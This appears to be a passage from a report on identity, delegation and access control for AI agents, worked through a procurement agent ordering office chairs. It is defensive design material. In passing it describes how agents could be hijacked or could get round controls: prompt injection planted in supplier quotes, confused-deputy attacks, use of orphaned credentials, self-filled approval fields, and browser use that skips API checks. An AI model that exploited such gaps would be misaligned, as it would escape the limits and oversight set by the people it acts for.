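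"Fair and contestable" doesn't give software a specific condition to check. The cheapest supplier may be a large firm that can afford to undercut a local one, and reasonable people disagree about whether the ranking should account for that. Koch considers the requirement too open-ended to encode safely as a check before each action. A company could instead require the agent to always collect three quotes, but the agent could still rank them unfairly. To detect this problem, Koch would ask whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective or reduces it to a misleading shortcut.

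The norm can still shape the system. Engineers can design the ranking to produce reasons, auditors can look for patterns across hundreds of purchases, and a supplier can complain to a person. These measures take longer than a runtime check and require more judgment, but they are concrete enough for a company to assign and pay for. Zhao finds a similar limit in records, which cannot establish whether an agent obeyed a rule that depends on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information.

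This explanation accounts for little of the vagueness about identity, permissions and logs. Koch lists least privilege, limited authorization, logging and approval gates among the norms that translate relatively well, and fairness, proportionality and impact on society among those that don't. The main exception is the word "necessary" in the third requirement. Somebody has to judge what an agent will need before anyone knows what it will do, as NIST's open question about least privilege suggests.

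The table is not evidence that the method works. Koch describes the paper as a position and a method, leaves empirical tests to future work, and relies on public summaries of the ISO standards instead of a clause-by-clause reading. The case study is a worked example with no running agent. It can't show whether two teams would place the same requirement in the same layer, or how many good orders the resulting checks would block.

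### Who gains from adopting first

A spending check helps the chair company even if no supplier knows about it, but an agent ID helps only if suppliers recognise it. Suppliers have little reason to build software that reads IDs when few agents have them, and companies have little reason to issue IDs that no supplier reads. A supplier that turned away agents without an ID would lose their orders to a competitor.

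Proposals for agent IDs may stay at the level of an outline partly because a format becomes a standard only when a large group agrees on it. A researcher can publish an exact format but usually can't bring the parties together to agree on it.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Alan Chan expects private companies to build most of the infrastructure agents need. Users prefer agents they can control, so developers have a reason to offer limited and revocable permissions, previews of actions, undo functions and monitoring. Websites want to keep out malicious agents and let in those that buy things, so they have a reason to ask agents to identify themselves. Developers also want their agents to interact with other agents, which requires compatible protocols. Chan suggests that the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium could coordinate these protocols,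 largely by extending existing standards.

Chan admits that companies' interests and users' interests can diverge. A developer might set the default spending limit too high, or hide the undo button for certain actions. In an earlier paper, Chan and colleagues were more pessimistic about companies' willingness to help users restrain agents. Credit cards partly support both views, since private companies built the networks, but it took regulation to make fraudulent charges easier to dispute.

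Developers have the least incentive to prevent risks that spread across many companies. If several retailers use the same AI company's agent to manage their stock, an attacker could hijack the agent at all of them by planting one prompt injection on a supplier's website. Few retailers choose an agent for its resistance to such attacks, so its developer earns little by preventing them. Chan therefore sees a stronger case for government involvement in shared monitoring, which would pool anonymised data from many companies, and in "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. Finance adopted similar arrangements only after disasters. The US Securities and Exchange Commission standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council was created after the 2008 crisis.

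Chan thinks only one task clearly needs governments now. If a business wants its agent to present an official ID to a supplier, the government has to give the supplier a way to check it, for example by publishing a cryptographic key. Otherwise, Chan recommends that governments monitor developments. Consumer agencies could test whether users can control new agents and whether agents work across different systems. Cybersecurity agencies could help find weaknesses, and statistical agencies could measure adoption. If private infrastructure turns out badly, governments could convene companies to write standards, regulate them, or set up institutions to provide what is missing. Chan is wary of governments doing more right away because they may lack the technical capacity and users may fear surveillance.

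The argument assumes that companies respond fairly rationally to incentives, which Chan acknowledges they may not. If they do, the wait over agent IDs could end when a platform too large for sellers and buyers to avoid demands them, and thousands of companies would comply within months. But the platform might then recognise only its own IDs. Chan compares this to a business profile on Google Maps, which its owner cannot transfer to Yelp, and notes that there is no evidence yet of such problems with agents. The chair company could end up with a different ID for every marketplace, and none of its suppliers could see that the same agent was sending odd orders to the others.

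### The case for staying general

Vague guidance also has credible defenders. IMDA revised its framework within about four months of publishing it, and the drafts that Zhao examined are still changing. A law that named a protocol today might require companies to keep using it after engineers had switched to another. The Border Gateway Protocol shows how long an early design can last once everyone depends on it.

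Detailed rules can also favour whoever helps write them. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed requirements, such as mandatory registration of AI systems, could burden research and favour large companies that can afford to comply. Standards bodies rely mostly on contributions from industry. This does little harm when companies all want their devices to work together, but it is riskier when a standard determines how much those companies must spend on safety.

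AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that the board's practices were clear enough as principles and that their technology-neutral structure was appropriate, even though AIUC might seem to gain from strict prescriptions. It asked the board to add examples of the evidence an institution might keep, without requiring a particular format. It also warned that if many institutions relied on the same few assurance providers or testing methods, they could all be wrong in the same way.

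These are good reasons not to write MCP or OAuth into law, but weaker reasons for leaving a control undefined. A standard could say that, before an order leaves the company, software outside the model must compare the total with the limit the employee set, refuse the order if the total is higher, and record both figures. That requirement names no protocol and would still make sense if today's protocols disappeared. Koch's seven elements don't name one either. Zhao asks an organisation to fix several things before anyone checks a claim about its agent: its policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who or what writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao notes that the rules for doing this do not depend on the current drafts.

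General principles also need people who understand the technology well enough to apply them. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 crashes, in which engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had not fully understood the risks of the flight-control software, and it was classified as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. The principle of giving riskier systems more scrutiny was sound, but it did not help when regulators misjudged which systems were risky.

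The case for stopping at principles is stronger for agent IDs. A spending check can work differently in every company, but software at the chair company and at its suppliers has to agree on the exact form of an ID, so someone must choose one and accept its mistakes. Waiting for a better design can also entrench bad habits, because companies are meanwhile connecting agents with static API keys and employees' passwords, and someone will have to replace each of those connections later.

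## Tying an agent's actions to a responsible party

Before the chair company can replace an employee's password or a static API key with a better credential, it has to decide what that credential should identify. OpenAI advises enterprises to distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent, its runtime and its task. An order for office chairs involves at least four identities, and how much business a supplier would stop by blocking one depends on which one it blocks.

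| Identity | In the chair order | What blocking it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a developer's language model | Agents at thousands of unrelated companies |
| Agent | The company's procurement agent: the model with its instructions, tools and settings | Everything the company buys through that agent |
| Instance | The copy that started at 10:38 to buy forty chairs | This one task |
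| Principal | The employee, and behind them the company | Every order on that person's or company's authority |

The supplier needs the principal's identity to collect its 5,600 euros and the instance's identity to work out what went wrong. The model's name is much less useful, because the same model may draft poems for one customer and transfer money for another. In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked industry which metadata an agent's identity needs and how to bind that identity to a human's.

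### How the agent gets a token

OAuth 2.0, which the IETF published in 2012, lets a person give one program limited access to another service without handing over a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who lets a calendar service read an itinerary held by an airline. In OAuth's terms, the calendar service is the client and the airline's system is the resource server. An authorization server signs the traveller in and issues the calendar service a token for reading the itinerary.

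At the chair company, the procurement agent is the client, the purchasing system is the resource server, and the company runs the authorization server. The usual sequence has five steps:

1. The agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's client ID, the scopes it wants and a hash (a short fingerprint) of a new random secret.
2. The authorization server signs the employee in and shows what access the agent has requested. The employee types the password only here, so the agent never sees it.
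3. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code.
4. The agent sends the code and the random secret directly to the server. The server checks the secret against the hash from the first step and returns an access token. This check, called PKCE, makes the code useless to a program that intercepts it.
5. The agent presents the token to the purchasing system, which checks the signature, expiry and scopes before doing anything.

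In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) distinguishes two necessary checks: that the agent is the program it claims to be, and that an identified user meant to delegate particular permissions to it. Agents make the second check harder. Software can record a click on a consent page as a clear grant of permission, but an employee may instead forward a long email thread with the words "please sort this out", leaving the agent to infer what authority the employee meant to give it.

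Ordinary scopes don't help much either, because one such as "create orders" has no place for the 6,000-euro limit.

### Exchanging it for a narrower one

The first token is for the company's own purchasing system. To buy from the supplier, the agent needs another token, which it can get through Token Exchange, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2020.

The agent sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token represents the employee, and the actor token proves the agent's identity. The agent also names the supplier's order system as the audience, meaning the service that should accept the new token, and requests only the scopes it needs there. If both tokens are valid and company policy lets this agent act for this employee, the server issues the new token.

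Assume for now that the supplier accepts tokens from the chair company's server. The contents could look like this, with simplified names and with clock times in place of the count of seconds that real tokens use:

```json
{
  "iss": "chair-company-authorization-server",
  "sub": "employee-2041",
  "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent/run-7f3" },
  "aud": "supplier-order-system",
  "scope": "catalogue.read order.create",
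  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase_order",
    "item": "office chair",
    "max_quantity": 40,
    "max_total_eur": 6000
  }],
  "iat": "10:40",
  "exp": "10:45",
  "jti": "token-88c1"
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the company's authorization server. The subject ("sub") is the employee whose authority the agent is using, and the actor ("act") is the running instance of the agent. The audience ("aud") is the supplier the token is meant for, so any other supplier should reject it. The token was issued at 10:40 and expires at 10:45, and its unique number ("jti") lets an investigator match an order to the exact grant that authorized it. The authorization server signs all of this, so changing 40 to 400 would invalidate the signature.

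The spending limit uses another published extension, Rich Authorization Requests. According to NIST, it was developed because people were dissatisfied with the fixed, coarse scopes in traditional tokens. The extension lets a service define its own detailed permissions. The supplier's software can therefore enforce the limit only if the supplier has already defined a purchase-order permission with a maximum quantity and total.

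The actor field is optional in Token Exchange. Without it, the token represents only the employee, and the supplier can't tell from its log whether a person or an agent acted. The standard's term for this is impersonation. South wants agents to stop impersonating users and instead prove the scope delegated to them, while remaining distinguishable from the users they act for.

### A grant that the user signs

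South and colleagues propose a design in which the person also signs the grant. They want an outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, and that the agent acts for a specific human and has permission for what it is trying to do. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that adds information about who has signed in.

The employee signs in with an OpenID Provider, the service that vouches for users' identities, and registers the agent there. An agent vendor could register each agent automatically when a user creates it. The employee then issues the agent a delegation token, which a supplier can check with the provider.

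The design uses three tokens. The user's ID token is the one people already use for everyday logins. The agent ID token might contain only a unique identifier, or also documentation, known limitations and the agent's relationships to other AI systems. The delegation token is new and refers to the other two, for example by including their hashes, so a thief cannot attach it to a different agent. It also contains the scope, an expiry time or an address for checking revocation, and optionally a summary of the agent's goal and an address to which the supplier can send log entries.

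South and colleagues show why the extra information is useful with the example of a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the record and adds a standard caveat that everyone overlooks. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a human to review the video.

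The user's signature matters in a dispute. Only the company's server signed the token printed above, so an employee could say that somebody at the company issued it without asking. With a delegation token, the employee signs the grant with their own private key. But they then have to keep that key safe, and many people already struggle to keep a password safe.

A signed token can still contain the wrong limits. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies the data and tools it may use. They recommend basing limits on resource scoping, because ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "this folder is read-only" even when an attacker has manipulated the model. An employee could describe the limits in plain language, a language model could translate them into formal rules, and the employee could review and correct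 those rules before approving them. South and colleagues leave the robustness of this translation to future work. If the model wrote a limit of 60,000 instead of 6,000 and the employee approved it without checking, the token would carry a valid signature for the wrong limit.

South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. The holder can choose to reveal only some of a credential's contents, and a supplier can check it without asking a central provider, so the provider doesn't learn where the agent shops. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting their audience, and developers would have to redo much of that work for verifiable credentials. South and colleagues expect mixtures of the two to be the most practical.

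### Proving which program is running

Token Exchange needs proof of the agent's own identity, but a password in a configuration file could be copied just as a key can. NIST points enterprises to SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIFFE gives each running program, or workload, an identifier made up of the organisation's trust domain and a path, such as "purchasing/procurement-agent".

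The program can get this identity without storing a secret. It sends a request to a local SPIFFE service, which checks facts that the program can't easily fake, such as the machine it runs on, its user account on that machine or the software image that started it. If these match an entry that an administrator made earlier, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token and renews it automatically. The agent can then present the certificate or token to the authorization server to prove its identity.

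SPIFFE identifies software, so it can show that a request came from the company's procurement agent, but not which employee gave the instruction or whether a hidden line in a price quote changed it. Copies of the same program often share one SPIFFE identifier, so a company that wants to distinguish run 7f3 from another run has to give them separate identifiers or add a run number to the token. SPIFFE also suits servers better than laptops. NIST says that agents running on employees' own computers make it hard to keep a central list of agent identities.

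A separate standard, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), makes stolen tokens harder to use. Ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. DPoP ties the token to a private key that the agent uses to sign each request, so someone who finds a copy of the token in a log can't use it without the key. An attacker who controls the agent can still use both the token and the key.

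### What MCP requires, and which parts are standards

MCP's initial design did not include authentication, according to South, and its developers later settled on OAuth 2.1, a revision that consolidates OAuth 2.0 and makes PKCE mandatory. Authorization remains optional under the MCP specification of November 2025, but a remote tool server that uses it must direct the agent to an authorization server. The agent must specify which tool server it wants a token for, and the tool server must reject tokens intended for any other recipient and never pass the agent's token on to another service.

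That last rule prevents a tool server from reusing the employee's authority elsewhere, so if the agent reaches the supplier's catalogue through an MCP server, that server needs its own credential for the catalogue. South found in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how to get one, and that developers often wrote their own solutions.

South also criticised how new MCP clients registered. Any program could register itself and receive credentials, which left servers with many anonymous clients. In the November revision, the preferred method is for a client to publish a description of itself at a web address it controls and use that address as its ID. A server can then tell who controls the address, but not who is using the client.

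Several other pieces are still drafts at the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless somebody updates it. A working group may adopt a draft and take over the text, but the draft becomes a standard only after review and broad agreement.

| Mechanism | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests, DPoP | Issue tokens, narrow them, add detail and tie them to a key | Published IETF standards |
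| OpenID Connect | Tells services who has signed in | Published OpenID Foundation standard |
| Verifiable Credentials | Let a holder prove selected claims | Published World Wide Web Consortium standard |
| SPIFFE | Identifies running software | Published open specification from outside the IETF |
| OAuth 2.1 | Consolidates OAuth 2.0 and later security advice | IETF working-group draft |
| WIMSE, Transaction Tokens, Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Carry identity and authority between systems | IETF working-group drafts |
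| AIMS | Applies existing identity standards to agents | Individual submission to the IETF |
| Delegation token of South and colleagues | Records a user's signed grant to an agent | Research proposal |

The chair company could issue the token printed above using only finished standards, all of which predate the current wave of agents. The drafts mostly cover cases that involve a second agent or a second company. AIMS, whose logging rules Zhao examined, entered the IETF as an individual submission, so a vendor that advertises compliance with it is claiming to follow a proposal from a few people.

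### Giving a sub-agent less

Suppose the procurement agent creates one sub-agent to compare prices and another to place the order. The first only needs to read the catalogue. The second needs to place a single order of up to 5,600 euros, the price of the chosen offer. Neither needs access for more than a few minutes.

Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. If S stands for a set of scopes, T for an expiry time and B for a budget, each sub-agent i should satisfy

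Sᵢ ⊆ S, Tᵢ ≤ T, and B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ B.

The first two conditions are easy to check one token at a time, but this isn't enough for the budget. Two ordering sub-agents could each have a limit of 5,600 euros, which is below the employee's 6,000, and together spend 11,200. Some software has to add up the amounts the agent has already delegated. A signed token cannot do this by itself because it doesn't change when another token is issued.

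Token Exchange imposes none of these conditions and leaves the policy to the authorization server's operator. The standard lets a token list a chain of actors, with the current sub-agent outermost and the agent that delegated to it nested inside. Services should base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only. The supplier could therefore record that the procurement agent was involved, but should not use that entry to decide whether to accept the order.

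The chain can also be lost. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post on the blog of the authorization vendor Permit.io, describes agent A calling agent B, which calls service C. C often receives B's credential but not what the original user wanted or forbade, unless the designers deliberately pass that information along. Permit.io has a product to sell, but South similarly concludes that agents that create sub-agents produce complex chains with no clear way to reduce scope at each link.

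NIST describes Transaction Tokens as one attempt to pass authority along a chain of delegation while narrowing it along the way. IMDA advises against letting agents pass on their authority, so a company following that advice would have to authorize each sub-agent directly, which is safer but considerably less convenient.

### When the order leaves the company

The token above worked because the supplier accepted the chair company's authorization server. A supplier with two thousand business customers would need a separate arrangement with each one, including the customer's signing keys and a shared understanding of what "order.create" permits. South says that existing OAuth frameworks work well within one trust domain, such as when a company's agents use its internal tools while the user waits, but may be inadequate across domains.

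The Identity Assertion grant would reduce the work. Roughly, the company's identity provider signs a statement about the employee, and the supplier's authorization server issues its own token in exchange. The supplier still has to recognise the identity provider and decide what the employee may do on its systems.

Delegation is harder when a task outlasts the agent's access token. The employee wants the chairs by the end of the month, so the agent may need to chase the delivery two weeks later, when the first token has long expired and the employee may be on holiday. The company must then let the agent renew its access without the employee, which weakens the limits that the short expiry was supposed to provide. Shared agents are even harder to handle. If a junior employee and the finance director both give instructions in one chat channel, it is unclear whose authority the order should carry.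 South found no popular protocol for such cases.

An agent may also avoid using tokens. If it operates the supplier's website through a browser, reading the screen and clicking, it bypasses the controls on the supplier's programming interface. NIST regards consumer services as the harder case because a business has little or no control over a customer's agent and may struggle to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is looking at agent credentials bound to users' identities, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

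NIST's plans cover only part of the supplier's problem. *Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reported that the agency's February 2026 project did not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses as well as enterprise ones, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

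Until some of this works, buyers and sellers in the US have to rely on older protections. At the conference the article covers, Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove, who also spoke there, objected that cards are not strongly bound to an identity. Those regulations don't help much with four hundred chairs bought on account, because no card was involved.

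### Identifying the agent without naming the person

Every supplier can also see from the token which employee placed the order. A company might not mind, but a person whose agent books medical appointments and buys books might object to a single identifier that lets the clinic and the bookshop link their records about that person.

The August 2026 workshop behind Hadfield and colleagues' proposals suggested a registry of pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which give an agent a different identifier for each counterparty. The furniture dealer might know it as A17 and the lamp dealer as K42. The furniture dealer can recognise A17 when it returns and block it if it misbehaves, but the two dealers cannot tell from the identifiers that they are serving the same agent. OpenID Connect already offers this kind of identifier for human users.

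Chan and colleagues wanted agent IDs partly so that five suppliers who received odd orders could see that the same agent had sent them all. Pairwise identifiers protect privacy, but they prevent this unless the suppliers report to the registry. The registry would have to hold the connections between identifiers, or some way to reconstruct them, which would make it an attractive target for thieves and governments. Much would depend on who runs it and what evidence it requires before revealing a connection.

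Copying and merging agents complicates the proposal. A company can duplicate a running agent, including its memory, in seconds. If fifty copies share the identifier A17, a supplier that blocks one hijacked copy also blocks the other forty-nine. If each copy gets a new identifier, an agent with a bad record can get a clean one by being copied. When two agents' memories and tools are combined in a third, it isn't clear which record the new agent should inherit. Human identity systems offer little guidance because people can't be copied or merged.

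A partial solution is to attach the record to the person behind the agent. *Human-Anchored, Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation responding to NIST's questions, would tie every agent to a verifiably real and unique human without disclosing anything else about them. Fifty copies of an agent would then lead back to one person, whatever identifiers they carried. The proposal uses pseudonyms that differ from service to service, much like the registry's. An agent's identity may persist, but its authority lasts only for a task.

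Proof that a real human is behind an order suits consumers better than companies. A company's procurement agent may serve three hundred employees and stay in use after most of them have left, and the company owes the money for its orders. A supplier also cannot invoice someone it knows only to be a real human, so for purchases on credit it would still need a legal name or an intermediary that promises to provide one.

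### How long a withdrawn token keeps working

If the chair company notices at 10:41 that run 7f3 is behaving strangely and withdraws its authority, whether the agent stops depends on how the supplier checks tokens. In an offline check, the supplier verifies the signature and expiry time without contacting the chair company. This is fast, but until the withdrawn token expires, the supplier cannot distinguish it from a valid one.

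With invented numbers, let the agent take 20 actions a minute. The most it can do after the withdrawal is

actions = rate × remaining lifetime.

If the token lasts 60 minutes and the company withdraws it immediately after issue, an agent taking 20 actions a minute can take up to 20 × 60 = 1,200 further actions before it expires. With a 5-minute token, the maximum is 20 × 5 = 100. If the company withdraws the token at a random moment in its lifetime, the averages are half that, 600 and 50. The shorter token has to be renewed twelve times an hour instead of once, which is a small burden for software, and the authorization server can refuse the next renewal after a withdrawal.

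A hundred actions may still be far too many if they are orders. The supplier could instead check the token online, by querying the authorization server before each action. A withdrawn token would then stop working almost immediately, but this agent alone would generate 20 queries a minute, and if the server went down, the supplier would have to either refuse good orders or risk accepting withdrawn tokens. A sensible policy would be to check offline when an agent reads the catalogue and online when it spends money.

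Delegation lengthens the delay. Suppose the agent uses the last seconds of its 5-minute token to get a second 5-minute token from the supplier's own authorization server, which has not been notified of the withdrawal. The agent can then act for almost ten minutes in total and take up to 200 actions. Token Exchange does not generally make a new token depend on the old one, so the two companies would have to arrange to notify each other of revocations.

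A token that names the agent instance lets a company stop one run without locking out the employee the agent is working for. But the company can only revoke credentials it knows about. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access. An old API key in a configuration file, for example, would still work after the company revoked the agent's token.

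### NIST's ten tenets

NIST published its ten tenets on 27 October 2026 in a post titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. More than 600 responses to the February concept paper shaped the tenets.

According to Biometric Update, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

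NIST intends the tenets to work together, and uses the "confused deputy" attack to show why. In this attack, someone without authority tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf, as happened through the hidden line in the supplier's quote. A delegation token alone would not prevent the leak, because the token would still be valid. NIST combines delegation and least privilege with a policy outside the agent and access decisions that are always the same for the same inputs.

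The chair company can already do much of this internally by giving the agent its own SPIFFE identity, issuing five-minute tokens that name the employee, and refusing to renew them. The parts that need a second organisation are harder, and NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. The OpenID Foundation (2026) had made a similar point to NIST, describing the identity layer that agents rely on as "still maturing in its use and deployment".

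Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said that standards are normally much more mature by the time his colleagues begin a project of this kind. He also said that more of the people who responded want to extend existing standards than want something new. NIST plans to test the tenets in demonstrations with commercial products and then publish a practice guide with example implementations and build details. The guide could show that the components work together in a laboratory, but the supplier would still have to decide whether to trust a token from a company it has never dealt with.

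## Deciding which actions an agent may take

A supplier that accepts the chair company's token can check only the limits written in it. The company has to decide on those limits, and its own software should stop a forbidden order before it reaches the supplier. The basic rule is that an agent may do something only if the agent's own permissions, its principal's permissions and the task all allow it. If A, P and T are the sets of actions that each allows, the agent's effective authority is their intersection:

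E = A ∩ P ∩ T

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly describes a task grant as delegating part of the user's authority to an agent, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy.

Suppose the procurement agent serves the whole company, so some of its permissions go beyond those of the employee who wants chairs.

| Action | Agent | Employee | Task | Result |
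|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier catalogues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place an order | Up to 8,000 euros | Up to 10,000 euros | Chairs, up to 6,000 euros | Chairs, up to 6,000 euros |
| Register a new supplier | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change the delivery address | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approve invoices | No | Yes | No | No |

For amounts, the intersection is the smallest limit. The third row matters most for security. The cheapest chairs may come from a supplier the company has never used, and the agent can register suppliers because it also works for the purchasing department. If the software ignored the employee's column, anyone in the company could register a supplier by asking the agent.

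In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) build a similar rule into software that sits between agents and their tools. The owner of a data source sets the maximum that any agent may do with it. A policy written for one agent can only reduce that maximum, and the credential for the data source sets an outer limit. They prove that, under stated conditions, no agent's policy can exceed the owner's maximum. A team could therefore tighten its own agent's limits without involving the owner. The proof covers one call at a time, so it does not rule out harm from many calls that are each within the limits.

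The task column is the hardest to fill in. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that an estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. The authority needed also depends on how the agent does the task. The procurement agent could compare three quotes on the company's own machines or upload them to an outside analysis service, which would require permission to disclose them. Removing unused permissions from the upload plan would not reveal that the local plan needs fewer. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its current grant and request more authority only if it finds none.

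Progent is a system that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), it can narrow the agent's permissions automatically but needs separate approval to expand them.

### One tool call, step by step

At 10:42 the model proposes an order for forty chairs at 5,600 euros. Joshi and colleagues' policy engine, AgenticRei, intercepts the call before it reaches the supplier and processes it in three steps.

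1. **Extract.** The software reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource. Here these are the procurement agent, creating an order, and the supplier's order system. It works from the structured tool call, so it doesn't have to interpret the model's prose.
2. **Evaluate.** The policy engine compares these facts with the company's rules.
3. **Apply.** The software sends the call on or returns a refusal to the agent. The model has no part in the decision.

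A spending rule also needs the quantity and the total, which the software has to extract from the call. Millstone and colleagues stress that a policy can govern only the fields the software extracts. If it leaves out the delivery address, no rule can restrict where the chairs are sent.

Their engine's third possible result is to hold the call for an outside decision. If the company requires approval above 5,000 euros, as in Koch's example, the order for 5,600 euros would wait for a person to approve it, even though it is within the employee's limit.

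AgenticRei refuses the call if the engine fails, times out or finds no matching rule. Kaptein and colleagues also recommend blocking by default wherever regulation requires enforcement. With this default, an engine outage stops every agent in the company, so they advise running backup systems.

Designers disagree about what to tell the agent after a refusal. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns feedback so that the agent can correct its call without bothering the user. Millstone and colleagues return only a failure, with no policy names or reasons. An explanation helps an agent that has misread the quantity, but it also helps an attacker work out exactly what a rule allows. The company could reasonably explain its spending limit, which the agent already has in its instructions, and keep its fraud checks secret.

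### Why the model should not check its own request

If a company instead wrote the limit into the prompt and had the model check each order itself, Millstone and colleagues point out that the same model would both read untrusted text and apply the limit. A line planted in a quote could then change both the order and the check.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give two further reasons not to rely on a model to check its own actions. Nobody can formally verify a model's behaviour against every hostile input, and a model's own check leaves no independent evidence of a policy decision. They still value training models to rank the user's instructions above text from outside, because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the policy engine.

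Software outside the model may know little about the reason for a call. Surapani and colleagues compare six places to check whether a call is allowed. Checks close to the resource are harder to bypass than checks close to the model, but they have less context.

| Where the check runs | What it can use for the chair order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name, quantity and price | The agent may reach the tool by another route |
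| In the harness | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Tied to one agent framework |
| In a wrapper around the tool | The exact contents of the order | Misses hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway or tool server | The token and the requested operation | May lack the employee's instruction |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Cannot tell a good order from a bad one |
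| At the supplier | The order and the customer's credential | Often sees only who holds the credential |

Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. The chair company could check the spending limit in the harness, which has access to the whole task, and check the token again at a gateway the agent cannot bypass.

### Roles, attributes and a short rule

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as allowing purchasers to create orders. A company with three hundred employees then has to maintain only a handful of roles. But a role's permissions are the same for every task, so the purchaser role would allow both an order for 6,000 euros and one for 60,000.

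Attribute-based access control uses facts about the request, such as the order total, the supplier's status and the time. It suits agents better than role-based access control because these facts change from one call to the next. The two work well together, since a system can use the employee's role to check whether they may buy things and then use the attributes to check whether a particular order may go ahead.

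The chair company's rules might look like this in Cedar, a policy language that Amazon created and Millstone and colleagues use in their prototype:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"procurement-agent",
  action == Action::"createOrder",
  resource in SupplierGroup::"approved"
)
when { context.total_eur <= context.task_limit_eur };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"createOrder",
  resource
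)
when { context.total_eur > 5000 }
unless { context.human_approved };
```

The first rule lets the agent order from approved suppliers within the task's limit. The second forbids any order above 5,000 euros without human approval. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Cedar therefore denies the order for 5,600 euros until somebody approves it. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so other software has to recognise that this denial means it should contact a person. Millstone and colleagues add annotations to their Cedar rules for this purpose.

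Cedar skips any rule that it cannot evaluate. If the company's software omitted "human_approved" from a request, Cedar would skip the prohibition in the second rule, and the permission would still apply. The company should therefore reject any request that lacks this field.

Surapani and colleagues warn that attribute-based decisions may rely on information produced by the model that the rules are meant to govern. To avoid this, the total should come from the order itself and the task limit from the signed token. The approval should come from a system that the agent cannot write to, because a model that could fill in "human_approved" itself could bypass the rule.

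A correct rule can also lose its restrictions before it reaches the service that carries out the action. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records the summary and the recipient, but the credential issued from it specifies only "send mail". The mail service correctly validates this credential and would let the agent send any message to Bob. Zhou and Zhang's test is whether the approved policy allows every effect that the finished system allows. The system may refuse more than the policy requires, though this can block some useful work.

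### From ordinary language to a rule

Few employees will write access rules in Cedar themselves. In an example from South and colleagues, a user lets an agent read and write the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. A language model lists the project's folders, writes a rule that allows access to them, and explicitly denies access to "financials2023". The user reviews the rule before it takes effect.

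The rule may not capture everything the user meant. The user excluded financial folders in general, but the rule names only one. If the rule allows access to everything else in the project, the agent can read a "financials2024" folder that an accountant adds in January. South and colleagues call this kind of problem contextual drift, where an old instruction no longer fits the resources that exist. They also note that people understand terms such as "sensitive data" differently in different contexts, and that users find it hard to compare long policies with their original instruction.

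The chair order has a similar ambiguity. The employee set a limit of 6,000 euros "in total" without mentioning tax. With German value-added tax at 19 percent, an offer of 5,600 euros before tax comes to 6,664. The rule "max_total_eur: 6000" seems to match the instruction, and the employee would probably approve it without noticing that someone still has to decide whether the limit includes tax.

Attackers can also target the translation step, because planted text that reaches the translating model could lead it to write a more permissive rule. South and colleagues suggest keeping instructions about permissions separate from ordinary chat. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues developed mostly at Google, goes further by having its model write a new policy for each task from the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. The model does this before the agent reads anything from outside, so text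 planted in a quote can't change the policy.

Sapien's policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls. A policy for the chair order might read:

```
search_suppliers* . read_quote* .
  create_order(total=PREDICATE(within_limit))
```

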